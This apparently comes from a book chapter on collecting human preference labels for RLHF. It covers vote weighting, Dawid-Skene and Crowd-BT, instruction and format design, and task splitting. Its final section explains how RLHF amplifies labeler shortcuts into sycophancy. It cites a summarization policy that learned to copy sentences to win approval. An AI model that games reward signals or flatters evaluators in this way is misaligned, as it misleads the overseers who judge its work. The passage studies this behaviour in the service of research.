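A majority vote gives a careless worker as much influence as a careful one. A requester who knows each worker's accuracy can do better by multiplying each vote by log[a/(1 − a)], where a is the accuracy of the worker who cast it. A worker who is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and one who is right 70 percent of the time gets 0.85, so the more accurate worker outvotes two of the less accurate ones. A worker who guesses gets a weight of zero. Snow and colleagues estimated workers' error rates from items that experts had labeled and used a version of this rule. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.0 percentage points on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and by 3.4 points on a task about the order of events.

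Their method needs some expert labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had shown how to do without them. They were concerned with errors in patients' medical records, long before online crowd work existed. Their model has three parts:

- Each item has a true label, which nobody observes.
- Each possible label has a frequency p(k), the share of items whose true label is k.
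- Each worker w has an error table e_w(a|k), which gives the probability that the worker answers a when the true label is k.

The error table can describe more than overall accuracy. One worker may call too many things offensive, for instance, and another too few. If the frequencies and error tables were known, the probability of each possible true label would follow from the workers' answers:

P(true label is k) ∝ p(k) × e_1(a_1|k) × e_2(a_2|k) × …

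Here a_1 is the first worker's answer, a_2 is the second's, and ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, for a given true label, the workers' errors are independent.

To estimate the error tables one needs the true labels, and to estimate the true labels one needs the error tables. The solution is to start with a guess and alternate between the two. Suppose three workers, Ana, Ben and Cal, decide whether eight comments are rude or fine. The share of votes for "rude" serves as the first guess:

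| Comment | Ana | Ben | Cal | First guess that it is rude | After 1 round | After 4 rounds | After 7 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rude | rude | rude | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | rude | rude | rude | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | fine | fine | rude | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 4 | fine | rude | fine | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 5 | fine | fine | rude | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
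| 6 | fine | rude | fine | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 7 | fine | fine | fine | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 | fine | rude | rude | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Each round has two steps.

1. **Estimate the error tables from the current guesses.** The first guesses add up to four rude comments and four fine ones. Ana called two of the four rude comments rude, or 50 percent, and none of the fine ones. Ben called 3.33 of the rude ones rude, or 83 percent, and 1.67 of the fine ones, or 42 percent. Cal's figures are the same as Ben's.
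2. **Update the guesses from the error tables.** For comment 8, which only Ana called fine, the product for "rude" is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.83 × 0.83 = 0.17. For "fine" it is 0.5 × 1 × 0.42 × 0.42 = 0.09. The probability of "rude" is therefore 0.17/(0.17 + 0.09), or about 0.67.

After one round, the estimate for comment 8 hasn't changed, but comments 3 to 6 look less likely to be rude. In the next round, Ana therefore seems to have missed fewer rude comments, and Ben and Cal seem to have raised more false alarms. This gives more weight to Ana's "fine" on comment 8, and the estimated probability that the comment is rude falls below one half in the fourth round and approaches zero with further rounds. The method ends up with Ana's answer instead of the majority's because Ben and Cal each called other comments rude when neither of the other two workers did.

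Dawid and Skene described the procedure as slow but sure. With only eight comments, its result is not very trustworthy, because it estimates seven quantities from 24 answers, and Ana may simply have missed some sarcasm. The amount of data it needs grows quickly with the number of categories, because the number of quantities to estimate is proportional to the number of workers times the square of the number of categories (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024, *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*).

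Workers don't all have to answer every item. According to the documentation of Stan, a statistical modeling language, extending the method to incomplete data is fairly simple. But some items need several answers, because if every item had only one, the method could not compare one worker's answers with another's.

### Three labels in the summarization project

That was nearly the situation in OpenAI's summarization project. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison to cover as many comparisons as possible, but they collected several for a shared pool used for calibration, which allows a direct test of voting. On comparisons with enough labels, a single labeler agreed with researchers 72 percent of the time, and the majority of three labelers agreed 77 percent of the time.

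If labelers' errors were independent and the researchers were always right, the majority should have reached 81 percent. One possible reason for the shortfall is that labelers shared errors. Another is that the researchers' own choices were unreliable, since they agreed with one another only 73 percent of the time on one set of summaries. A rough calculation shows what each explanation would imply:

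| | Reported | Independent errors, perfect researchers | Shared errors, perfect researchers | Independent errors, fallible researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One labeler agrees with a researcher | 72% | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Two labelers agree with each other | 72% | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| Majority of three agrees with a researcher | 77% | 81% | 77% | 78% |
| Majority of three is right | unknown | 81% | 77% | 92% |

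The column on shared errors assumes that a fifth of the comparisons mislead most labelers. Each labeler has only a 24 percent chance of being right on those, and an 84 percent chance on the rest. Adding labelers could never raise the majority's accuracy above 80 percent. The last column assumes that a researcher is right 84 percent of the time, which would produce the 73 percent agreement between researchers, and that a labeler is right 82 percent of the time.

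Both explanations fit the reported figures about equally well. In one case, voting can't correct a fifth of the comparisons; in the other, it works very well and only appears to fall short because the researchers make mistakes too. The researchers' disagreements with one another favor the second explanation. But the reported percentages came from different sets of comparisons and are uncertain by a few points, and both explanations are probably partly true. The calculation also assumes that one summary in each pair is better, which is doubtful when people want different things from a summary.

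None of these figures would reveal an error that labelers and researchers share, such as a preference for confident-sounding summaries. Collecting more votes wouldn't reveal it either. Researchers would need another method, such as checking the summaries' claims against the original posts.

### Reliability in the pairwise model

The usual loss function for reward models has no term for the labeler, so a guess counts as much as a careful choice. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward model this way, even though they had estimates of how often each labeler agreed with researchers.

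A method for including reliability had existed since 2013. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, wanted to rank things such as search results from workers' comparisons. They extended the Bradley–Terry model by giving each worker k a reliability η_k. This is the probability that the worker's choice agrees with the true preference. Their method, Crowd-BT, predicts that worker k will pick A over B with probability

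P(k picks A) = η_k σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η_k) σ(r_B − r_A)

As before, r_A and r_B are the scores of A and B, and σ turns the difference between them into a probability. If η_k is 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If η_k is 0.5, the result is always 0.5, so the worker's choices have no effect on the scores. If η_k is 0, the worker reliably picks the wrong answer, perhaps after misreading the instructions, and the formula reverses their choices, which makes them more useful than guesses.

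Suppose a reward model scores A above B, but a labeler picks B. The following figures show how strongly this choice pushes on the difference between the scores under each loss:

| Labeler's reliability | A leads by 1 point | A leads by 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the usual loss) | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

Under the usual loss, an accidental click on an obviously worse output affects the reward model almost as much as any label can. When the loss accounts for labeler reliability, it treats the same click as a probable mistake, and the click has little effect. But this loss also discounts the label of someone who has noticed a real fault that the reward model misses. Outputs with such faults score highly despite being bad, so a policy trained on the reward model can learn to produce them. A developer who uses this method should therefore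 have people review some of the labels that contradict a confident score.

Much as in the rude-comment example, Chen and colleagues alternated between fitting the scores with the reliabilities held fixed and fitting the reliabilities with the scores held fixed. They suggested starting with every reliability at 1 if workers on average did better than guessing, or with results from gold questions if many workers were likely to be bad. They also gave each item one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against a fixed opponent. Otherwise, the score of an item that had never lost could increase without limit.

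In principle, labelers' reliability could be estimated even if every comparison in a preference dataset had only one label. The reward model learns from many labelers across many prompts, so each labeler's choices can be compared with its scores. This requires the dataset to record who gave each label and to include enough labels from each person. It also assumes that there is a single true preference, so a careful labeler with unusual tastes would be rated as unreliable for disagreeing with the rest.

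The method can also help decide what to label next. Chen and colleagues chose the worker and the pair together, balancing testing workers on clear pairs against settling uncertain ones. They reported reaching 90 percent of the best accuracy at 3 percent of the full labeling cost. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Jiao and Lin, 2016) developed the same idea as a way to divide a limited budget among workers who differ in reliability and pairs that differ in ambiguity.

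RLHF developers seem to have been slow to adopt this work. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish systems that combine labels before training on them from systems that learn the task and the workers' error rates together. They treat the use of such crowdsourcing methods in RLHF as an emerging topic, eleven years after Crowd-BT. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) studied the quality of preference data in *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling*, but their training loss had no term for the labeler.

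### Are more comparisons worth more than repeats?

The argument for collecting only one label per comparison is that labeling a new comparison improves a reward model more than relabeling an old one. A rough calculation partly supports this. If each right label counts as +1 and each wrong label as −1, single labels that are right 72 percent of the time average 0.44, and a majority vote of three such labels, which is right 81 percent of the time, averages 0.62. The number of labels needed to average out the noise is inversely proportional to the square of this average, so the three labels used in a vote are worth only (0.62/0.44)², or about two, labels on separate comparisons.

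Single labels are therefore better value if comparisons cost nothing to prepare. If preparing a comparison costs more than one label, the three-way vote is better value. If voting raises accuracy only to 77 percent, the vote is worth about 1.5 single labels, and it is better value only when preparing a comparison costs more than three labels.

This suggests different policies for different projects. For summaries, the prompts were existing Reddit posts and a model wrote the candidates, so new comparisons were easy to produce and collecting one label for each was reasonable. In Anthropic's conversation project, workers had to think of and type a request before they could compare anything. Getting a second label would have taken less time, because another worker could have just read the finished conversation and judged it.

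The calculation assumes a learner that averages over noisy labels. Sheng and colleagues found cases where relabeling was better than labeling new items even when the new items were free, possibly because decision trees can fit individual wrong labels. A large neural network can also fit wrong labels, especially if it is trained on the same ones many times. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models on each comparison only once, which should limit the problem. If the models averaged well over the noise, that would also explain why dropping the weaker labelers' data did not help.

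Hu and colleagues, from Renmin University of China and the video company Kuaishou, provide some evidence in the other direction. They trained some reward models on about 54,000 pairs filtered by GPT-4, and others on the roughly 30,000 of these pairs that remained after human review. The smaller set gave slightly better models. Average accuracy on four collections of human preferences rose from 67.5 to 68.3 percent for their smaller model and from 70.4 to 71.4 percent for the larger one.

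The gain of about one point is small, and on one of the four collections the larger model got slightly worse. The reviewers removed unsuitable pairs as well as scoring the rest, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wrong labels. It shows that a developer can discard nearly half of a preference dataset without harm if people choose what to remove, but leaves open whether the review money would have been better spent on new comparisons.

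A developer can collect more labels for some items than for others. Sheng and colleagues' results suggest collecting one label per item first, then buying more only where both the label and the model's prediction are doubtful. In preference data, however, some comparisons are doubtful because the two outputs are equally good. More labels on these would confirm the tie but wouldn't improve the reward model much.

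### Language models as labelers

These methods don't require human workers. Ibrahim and colleagues explicitly allow for annotators that are trained programs, and a language model can compare two outputs for much less than a person would charge. Its usefulness depends on how often its choices are right and whether its mistakes differ from the other workers' mistakes.

For some tasks, models already predict a person's choice almost as well as another person would. When Hu and colleagues tested their larger reward model on OpenAI's summary comparisons, it picked the same summary as the labeler 71.4 percent of the time, while the labelers in that project had agreed with one another 72 percent of the time. The two figures may not cover the same comparisons, however, and Hu and colleagues also used public preference data, which could have made the test easier.

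Machine judges are most reliable on easy comparisons, such as those that Liu and colleagues' method picks as gold questions. A developer can accept machine labels for these and have people judge the harder ones.

Correlated errors are a bigger obstacle to replacing people. Suppose a developer asks n judges for their votes and any two judges' errors have a correlation of c. The average of their votes is then about as informative as that of

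n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent judges. If c is 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under two. Asking the same language model a hundred times removes the random variation in its answers but leaves whatever it consistently gets wrong. Using several different models should help more, though models trained on similar text may share many of the same errors.

Estimating reliability from agreement can make this worse. Suppose Ana is right 90 percent of the time on questions with two equally common answers. Ben and Cal both paste the questions into the same chatbot, which is right 80 percent of the time, so their answers always match. Ana agrees with them on 74 percent of the questions. Dawid and Skene's method assumes that workers make errors independently, so it estimates Ben's and Cal's accuracy at 100 percent and Ana's at 74 percent. It then returns the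 chatbot's answer every time, which makes the combined labels less accurate than Ana's alone despite the high agreement among workers.

A developer who mixes human and machine votes should count all answers from one model as a single vote. They also need some human labels that no model has influenced, to check for errors that the models share.

Hu and colleagues used both GPT-4 and people to select pairs of outputs for training a reward model. GPT-4 first rated each output from 1 to 5. The researchers then dropped pairs with equal ratings, which they thought would teach the reward model nothing, and pairs with very different ratings, which they thought it could already tell apart. This removed nearly 60 percent of the pairs. People reviewed the rest and rejected almost half of them.

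The reviewers never saw the pairs that GPT-4 had rated equally, so they could correct its mistakes only in the other pairs. If GPT-4 missed an invented fact in one answer, it could rate both answers equally, and the pair would be dropped before a person could notice the difference. Sending reviewers a random sample of the dropped pairs would show how often this happens.

Developers publish so little about how they collect preference data that it is hard for outsiders to tell how far language models have replaced human labelers across the industry. Hu and colleagues considered machine-labeled or public data adequate for the early stages of training a reward model. For later stages and specialized subjects, they recommended their slower process, which includes human review. Other developers may divide the work differently.

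## Instructions, answer formats and the division of tasks

Screening and voting help much less when the task is unclear, because careful workers can all misread an instruction in the same way. Kittur and colleagues suspected that this was common, and later researchers tried to measure how often tasks were unclear and how much this affected the answers.

### Unclear instructions

Gadiraju, Yang and Bozzon (2017) surveyed 100 CrowdFlower workers for *Clarity is a Worthwhile Quality*. Forty-nine percent said that up to 30 percent of the tasks they worked on were unclear, 37 percent put the share at 31 to 60 percent, and 14 percent put it higher. About 27 percent of the workers completed more than half of the unclear tasks they came across. A requester who receives only the answers can't easily tell carelessness from an honest guess about what the task meant.

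Workers were less critical when researchers showed them particular tasks. Gadiraju and colleagues had workers rate how clearly 7,100 tasks from Mechanical Turk conveyed the result the requester wanted and the steps for getting there. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. In *Confusing the Crowd*, Wu and Quinn (2017) showed workers 135 tasks, each from a different requester, and 125 scored at least 3 out of 5 for the quality of their instructions. The most common omission concerned payment, as 77 percent of the requesters did not explain what would lead them to reject an answer.

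The workers who gave these ratings only looked at the tasks, so they may have missed problems that appear when someone reaches the first borderline case. Wu and Quinn also suspected that requesters with bad tasks get bad results and leave the marketplace, so a sample of current tasks contains few of theirs. On the other hand, confusing tasks are annoying and easy to remember, which could have inflated the survey's estimates.

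Wu and Quinn tested whether better instructions improve answers by writing eight versions of one task, in which workers had to extract information from a picture and supply a shortened web address. The control version ignored seven common pieces of advice, such as to give examples and to use bullet points. Each of the other versions followed a different one of the seven. Fifteen workers did each version, and no version produced significantly more accurate answers than the control.

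This is weak evidence that instructions don't matter. With so few workers, a version had to differ from the control by 32 percentage points to count as significant, and the version that named the tools to use differed by 30. Workers did do significantly better when the instructions named the tools or gave examples than when the requester had only made sure that each question could stand alone. Many workers had forgotten to shorten the web address, and the two better versions both dealt with that mistake. Advice about instructions seems to help most when it addresses an error workers are actually making.

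Longer instructions can also drive workers away. The version that explained the grounds for rejection had 199 words, while the others averaged about 91. The share of workers who accepted the task after previewing it was 45 percentage points lower with this version than with the control. Wu and Quinn attributed this to the length, though a long passage about rejection may also have made the requester seem risky to work for.

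A requester can find out where workers go wrong by running a small trial. *Prototype Tasks* (2017) proposes that every new task begin with a few samples, which workers attempt and comment on before the requester publishes the rest. In a field experiment, tasks revised this way produced better work than the original designs. *BeaverTails* similarly reports that agreement rose after its criteria for harm were revised during the project.

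Manam and Quinn took nearly the opposite view in *WingIt*, arguing that requesters should be free to write instructions hastily. They developed methods for workers to resolve the ambiguities with little help, using their own judgment of what the requester needed. This saves the requester's time when the need is easy to guess, as with a request for a shop's opening hours. It is riskier when the requester wants "the better answer," because workers may settle questions the requester has never considered.

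### Order, wording and suggested answers

A task's design can affect people's answers even when the instructions are clear. Survey researchers have long known that answers depend on the wording and order of the questions, and *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) applies this knowledge to labeling. It describes an experiment in which people labeled text for offensive language and hate speech using five designs of the same task. Depending on the design, people labeled between 52 and 59 percent of the items offensive and between 27 and 34 percent hateful.

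The design also affected models trained on the labels. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accuracy on each class, ranged from 77 to 80 percent for offensive language and from 68 to 70 percent for hate speech. These differences are modest, but they came from the design of the labeling task alone. If a screen layout similarly raised the share of choices for output A from 52 to 59 percent, the gap between the two outputs' scores in the Bradley–Terry model would grow from 0.08 to 0.36.

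Earlier items can influence how workers judge later ones. A worker may judge a mildly rude comment more harshly after reading another rude one, or more leniently after reading something vile. Answers can also get worse as people tire. Eckman and colleagues recommend showing each worker the items in a different random order. This keeps order effects from always favoring the same items, although they can still influence individual answers.

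The same applies to the position of two outputs on a screen. Suppose labelers prefer model B's output 70 percent of the time when they compare properly, but in a fifth of the comparisons they pick whichever output is on the left. B wins 76 percent of the time if it is always on the left, 56 percent if it is always on the right, and 66 percent if its position is random. Shuffling turns the bias into random error, which does much less harm to training. Ziegler and colleagues shuffled the outputs in their final evaluations for this or a similar reason.

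Shuffling doesn't help when labelers are shown a suggested answer. Developers can save time by having a model fill in labels for people to confirm, but people may accept wrong labels that they would not have produced themselves. Eckman and colleagues illustrate this with a table that gives a company's emissions as 533, next to an AI suggestion of 523. Developers can measure how often labelers miss such errors by planting a few wrong suggestions and counting how many labelers accept.

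Eckman and colleagues also advise requesters to put definitions on the screen instead of behind a link, and to avoid "double-barreled" questions, which ask about two things but allow only one answer. "Which response is more helpful and honest?" is double-barreled, and "Which response is better?" is too, though less obviously.

### The meaning of "better"

Ziegler and colleagues gave labelers only a few lines of instructions for summaries, along with about 100 example comparisons. A good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. A bad one included information that was not in the text. Labelers had to decide for themselves whether a dull but accurate summary was better than a lively one with a small mistake, and the researchers themselves found it hard to make such choices consistently. The instructions also didn't mention copying, which became important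 later.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately did not define helpfulness in detail and let workers apply their own idea of it. They used separate tasks for helpfulness and harmfulness. In one, workers asked for assistance and picked the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful reply. This avoided a double-barreled question about both qualities, but the developers still had to decide how to balance the two goals in training.

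Letting workers use their own standards brings more views into the data than a researcher's rules would. It also makes quality harder to check. For example, the low agreement between Anthropic's workers and researchers may partly reflect different ideas of helpfulness.

OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT were more specific, but they changed during the project. When labelers produced training data, Ouyang and colleagues asked them to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because they cared more about these in the finished model. Labelers could therefore prefer a reply that did what the user asked but contained a false statement during training, then reject it in the same comparison during evaluation. This meant the researchers had trained the reward model on a somewhat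 different goal from the one they evaluated, and merging the two sets of labels would combine judgments based on different priorities.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, went further in specifying what labelers should prefer. WebGPT was an OpenAI model that searched the web and answered questions with quoted references. Labelers were to consider, roughly in this order:

1. whether the answer contained unsupported information
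2. whether it answered the core question
3. whether it offered further helpful information
4. how coherent it was, and whether its citations had errors
5. how much of it was irrelevant

Labelers decided whether a reliable reference supported each claim or whether it was common knowledge. The researchers did not ask them to judge whether the claim was true, which would have been difficult and subjective. Researchers and labelers agreed 74 percent of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one chose a tie and the other made a definite choice. This rule makes it easier to label claims consistently, but a false claim can pass if a reliable reference supports it.

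Nakano and colleagues dropped these detailed rules when they compared WebGPT's answers with popular answers on Reddit, because they worried that their criteria might not match what ordinary users valued. They hired new people, gave them short instructions on accuracy, coherence and usefulness, and removed the references from WebGPT's answers. They still considered the evaluation with detailed instructions more meaningful, partly because it was clearer what the labelers had judged. Detailed rules make labelers' judgments more consistent by replacing some of their preferences with the developer's, so a developer who wants to learn what people prefer has a reason to keep the instructions short.

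### Ratings and comparisons

Labelers can express the same judgment in several formats. One way to compare these formats is by how many bits of information an answer can carry. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely.

| Answer format | Most information per answer | Pairs with a known winner |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better of two outputs | 1 bit | 1 |
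| Pick the best of four | 2 bits | 3 |
| Rate one output from 1 to 10 | 3.3 bits | none |
| Rank four outputs | 4.6 bits | 6 |
| Rank nine outputs | 18.5 bits | 36 |

These are upper limits. Ziegler and colleagues began with ratings from 1 to 10, which in the best case would have given them more information per label, and abandoned them for several reasons:

- Good labelers used the scale differently, so the researchers had to adjust the scores before comparing them. One labeler's 5 might be another's 7.
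- Scores tended to pile up on a few values, such as 7 and 8. Someone who gave only those scores without reading could look like a good labeler and pass the quality checks.
- Scores drifted during training. As the model changed, labelers adjusted to what they were seeing, so a 7 late in the project did not mean the same as a 7 at the beginning.

A comparison avoids the first and last problems because only the order matters. If one labeler would rate two summaries 4 and 6 and another would rate them 7 and 8, both would pick the second. But their choices don't show whether either summary is good. Ziegler and colleagues reported that comparisons were almost as useful as ratings in experiments on artificial tasks. They had labelers choose among four outputs because reading the prompt took time, and showing more outputs per prompt made better use of that time.

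Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine outputs at once. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, which are not independent, as a labeler who misunderstands the prompt may get all 36 wrong. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together and treated each as a separate item, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs from one ranking together in training prevented the overfitting.

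In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether ratings and comparisons measure the same thing by collecting both for the same outputs, from people and from a language model. The preferences implied by the ratings disagreed with the direct comparisons about 60 percent of the time. Some of this disagreement must come from ties, since someone who rates both outputs 5 can still prefer one in a comparison. But people also seemed to value different things in the two formats. They gave higher ratings to denser responses but put more weight on accuracy in comparisons.

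The format also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues found that models trained on comparisons did better than models trained on ratings when evaluators compared each output with a reference answer, but not when evaluators rated the outputs. A developer who trains and tests with the same format can therefore conclude that a model is better when it only fits the format better. This finding leaves open whether people have stable preferences that either format could measure.

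Ratings are sometimes safer than comparisons. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as judges by giving outputs features that appealed to the judges without improving quality. This reversed about 35 percent of the judges' comparisons but only 9 percent of the preferences implied by their ratings. Some of the original objections to ratings are also weaker for machine judges, since a fixed model with a fixed prompt doesn't grow stricter during a project. The results may not apply to people, who have different weaknesses.

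Ziegler and colleagues suggested another way around the difficulty of picking one winner, which was to have labelers describe what is wrong with a summary or propose a correction. Two people may disagree about which problem is most important and still agree that each has found a real one, which makes their work easier to check. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) tested a related idea by having labelers mark the parts of an answer that were irrelevant, incorrect or incomplete, and training separate reward models on these kinds of error. The resulting policy made fewer errors than one trained on ordinary preferences.

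### Find-Fix-Verify and CrowdForge

Crowd work researchers had already built systems in which one worker found a problem and others checked the solution. Soylent (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) was an add-on for a word processor that sent a writer's text to workers on Mechanical Turk for shortening or proofreading. These tasks have no answer key, and workers who received a whole paragraph tended to do too little or too much. Some corrected one obvious spelling mistake and stopped, while others rewrote sentences that were fine. Soylent split the work into three stages, called Find-Fix-Verify:

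1. **Find.** About ten workers each mark passages that need work. The system keeps those that at least 20 percent of them marked.
2. **Fix.** For each passage, three to five workers write a replacement.
3. **Verify.** Three to five new workers see the replacements in random order and vote to remove bad ones.

Workers in the second stage can't choose the easiest problem in the paragraph or rewrite everything, because the first group has already chosen the passage. The final vote turns the open-ended question of how to improve a sentence into a choice among a few possible answers, so the usual voting methods apply. In tests, the shortening tool cut five texts to between 78 and 90 percent of their original length.

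CrowdForge (Kittur, Smus and colleagues, 2011) divided work by content. It borrowed its method from a technique for spreading computations over many machines:

1. **Partition.** A worker divides the job into parts, such as the section headings of an encyclopedia article.
2. **Map.** Several workers contribute to each part, for example by finding one fact each.
3. **Reduce.** Another worker combines the contributions, for example by turning a section's facts into a paragraph.

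Kittur and colleagues used it to produce articles about New York City. Readers rated these higher than articles that individual workers had written for similar pay, and about as high as the Simple English Wikipedia article on the city. Encyclopedia articles suit this approach well because readers can follow a section on transport without reading the one on history. An argument or a mystery story would be harder to divide, because each part depends on the others.

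### Splitting up a book

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, combined task division with RLHF. Their OpenAI project aimed to train a model to summarize novels of more than 100,000 words on average, which few labelers could read just to make one comparison. The procedure resembled CrowdForge's, but a program made the divisions and a model did most of the writing:

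1. The program split a book into about 200 passages of a few hundred words.
2. The model summarized each passage, with earlier summaries as context.
3. The program joined 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarized the result.
4. The process continued, usually for two more levels, until one summary covered the whole book.

Labelers wrote example summaries and compared the model's outputs at individual steps. Collecting data on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per item, because someone would have had to read each book. Dividing the task also made errors easier to trace, since a reader who doubted a claim in the final summary could follow it back through the levels to the original passage.

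The drawback was that labelers judged each summary only against the text directly below it, which at the higher levels was itself a set of summaries. If a lower summary had the wrong character dying, a summary that faithfully repeated the error would deserve a good mark, and the reward model would be trained to score it highly. Omissions also add up. If each summary has a 90 percent chance of keeping an important detail, the detail has a 66 percent chance of surviving all four levels. As one would expect, whole-book summaries received lower ratings than the summaries at any single step.

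Other errors came from judging a passage without its surroundings. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance, and the model summarized this as a marriage proposal. The earlier summaries supplied some context, but they couldn't show which details would matter later, such as a clue in a mystery. They also couldn't preserve a resentment that builds up through many small remarks, each too minor to include.

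Wu and colleagues could not judge the final summaries from ratings of the separate steps, so they ran an expensive evaluation in which two labelers read each of 40 new books and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries received a 6, and over 15 percent received a 5. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people, and they often read like lists of events.

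### Keeping the answer whole

Nakano and colleagues kept each WebGPT comparison as a single large task, despite the "conventional wisdom" that labeling should be quick and repeatable. They did not think they could easily break it into much simpler tasks, but considered this a promising direction for research. A comparison took about 10 minutes on average, which comes to about 3,600 hours for the roughly 21,500 they collected.

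Each labeler read the question and the first answer, rated how trustworthy its references were, and marked how well supported and relevant each claim was. They then did the same for the second answer, compared the two on several criteria, and gave a final overall rating. Because the same person checked the claims and gave the overall rating, they didn't have to rate an answer with a trivial unsupported claim below one that missed the point of the question.

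The researchers used only the final rating for training and merged "much better" with "better." Training the reward model to also predict some of the other information didn't significantly improve its accuracy. The intermediate steps could still have been useful if they made labelers check claims before choosing. For most of the project, labelers had to complete every step in 10 percent of the tasks but had to give only the final rating in the rest, so comparing the two groups could help show whether the extra work improved the choices.

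Dividing a judgment works best for faults visible in one place, such as a claim that its reference doesn't support, and less well for qualities that depend on the whole answer. For example, a reply about a medical symptom can leave out the one warning the reader needed even though every sentence in it is accurate. A labeler who sees the sentences separately has no reason to object to any of them.

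Wu and colleagues considered a compromise in which labelers would judge each summary against the part of the book it covered, using the lower-level summaries as an aid and returning to the original text when something seemed wrong. This might have caught some errors that built up between levels. They didn't try it because their models could take in only a limited amount of text, and because it would have complicated their software and made the labelers' task harder.

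## How labelers' shortcuts become model behavior

Judging an answer properly can take a long time, so labelers have an incentive to rely on features they can see at a glance, such as length or tone. In RLHF, the reward model learns this shortcut and training then teaches the policy to exploit it, so a slight tendency among labelers can become something the policy does almost every time.

### From a slight preference to a habit

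Suppose labelers compare pairs of equally good answers and choose the longer one 60 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the longer answer scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher. The policy can gain this small advantage on every prompt just by writing more. Gaining as much from quality would require a better answer each time, which is harder.

Ziegler and colleagues give a formula for the policy that earns the highest possible reward after the penalty β for departing from the starting model:

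π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

The starting model's probability for each output grows or shrinks by a factor that depends exponentially on the score. If long and short answers differ in nothing but length, training multiplies the ratio of long to short answers by e^(0.41/β), or 1.5^(1/β). The share of long answers after training then depends on β and on how common they were before:

| Long answers before training | β = 1 | β = 0.35 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
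|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 76% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 14% | 26% | 87% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 3% | 37% | 97% |

When β is 1 and the policy starts out equally likely to give either answer, it ends up matching the labelers' 60 percent. Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.35 for an early policy and 0.05 for their final ones. The table shows a limit, because real training usually stops short of the optimum and real answers also differ in quality. Even so, if fewer than 60 percent of labelers would choose the better answer when ignoring length, a bonus of 0.41 outweighs the difference in quality.

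Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this result for any trait that an answer either has or lacks. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that have the trait. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over those answers and m₀ the average over the rest. At the optimum, training changes the share by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

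The trait becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the starting model never produces the trait, p is zero and training cannot amplify it. Because m₁ and m₀ are averages of exponentials, the highest scores count most when β is small. A trait that lowers the score on average can therefore still spread if a few answers with it score extremely high.

### The policy that copied

Ziegler and colleagues' summarization project shows how this can happen. Their labelers had instructions to penalize invented information and, in news summaries, inexact quotations, but no instructions to penalize copying. After training on 60,000 labels, the policy copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time on news, although the researchers had built no copying mechanism into it.

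The policy copied selectively. It began its summary with the first three words of the text for 28 percent of all Reddit posts, but for only 0.2 percent of posts that opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay." Ziegler and colleagues could not tell whether the reward model had learned anything beyond a preference for copying, because the starting model also skipped such openings.

They then had three labelers vote on each of 1,024 texts per comparison:

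| Labelers preferred | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| the policy's summary to the human-written one | 96% | 84% |
| the policy's summary to the text's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| the first three sentences to the human-written summary | 97% | 89% |

Labelers voted somewhat more often for a program that always returned the first three sentences of a text than for a policy trained on 60,000 of their own choices.

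The first of the researchers' two explanations is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The starting model sometimes copied, its copied summaries were accurate, and labelers rewarded them. When the researchers checked summaries themselves, the policy was accurate on 26 of 30 Reddit posts and 29 of 30 news articles. A model trained only on human-written summaries was accurate on 8 and 19, because it often swapped names or ran separate sentences together.

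The first explanation doesn't account for labelers preferring copied sentences to summaries written by people. The second is that some labelers used copying as a quick test of quality. A labeler who mainly checks whether a sentence appears in the text can work fast, and so earn more where pay depends on output. The vendor ran checks while the policy was training, but they did not catch this in time.

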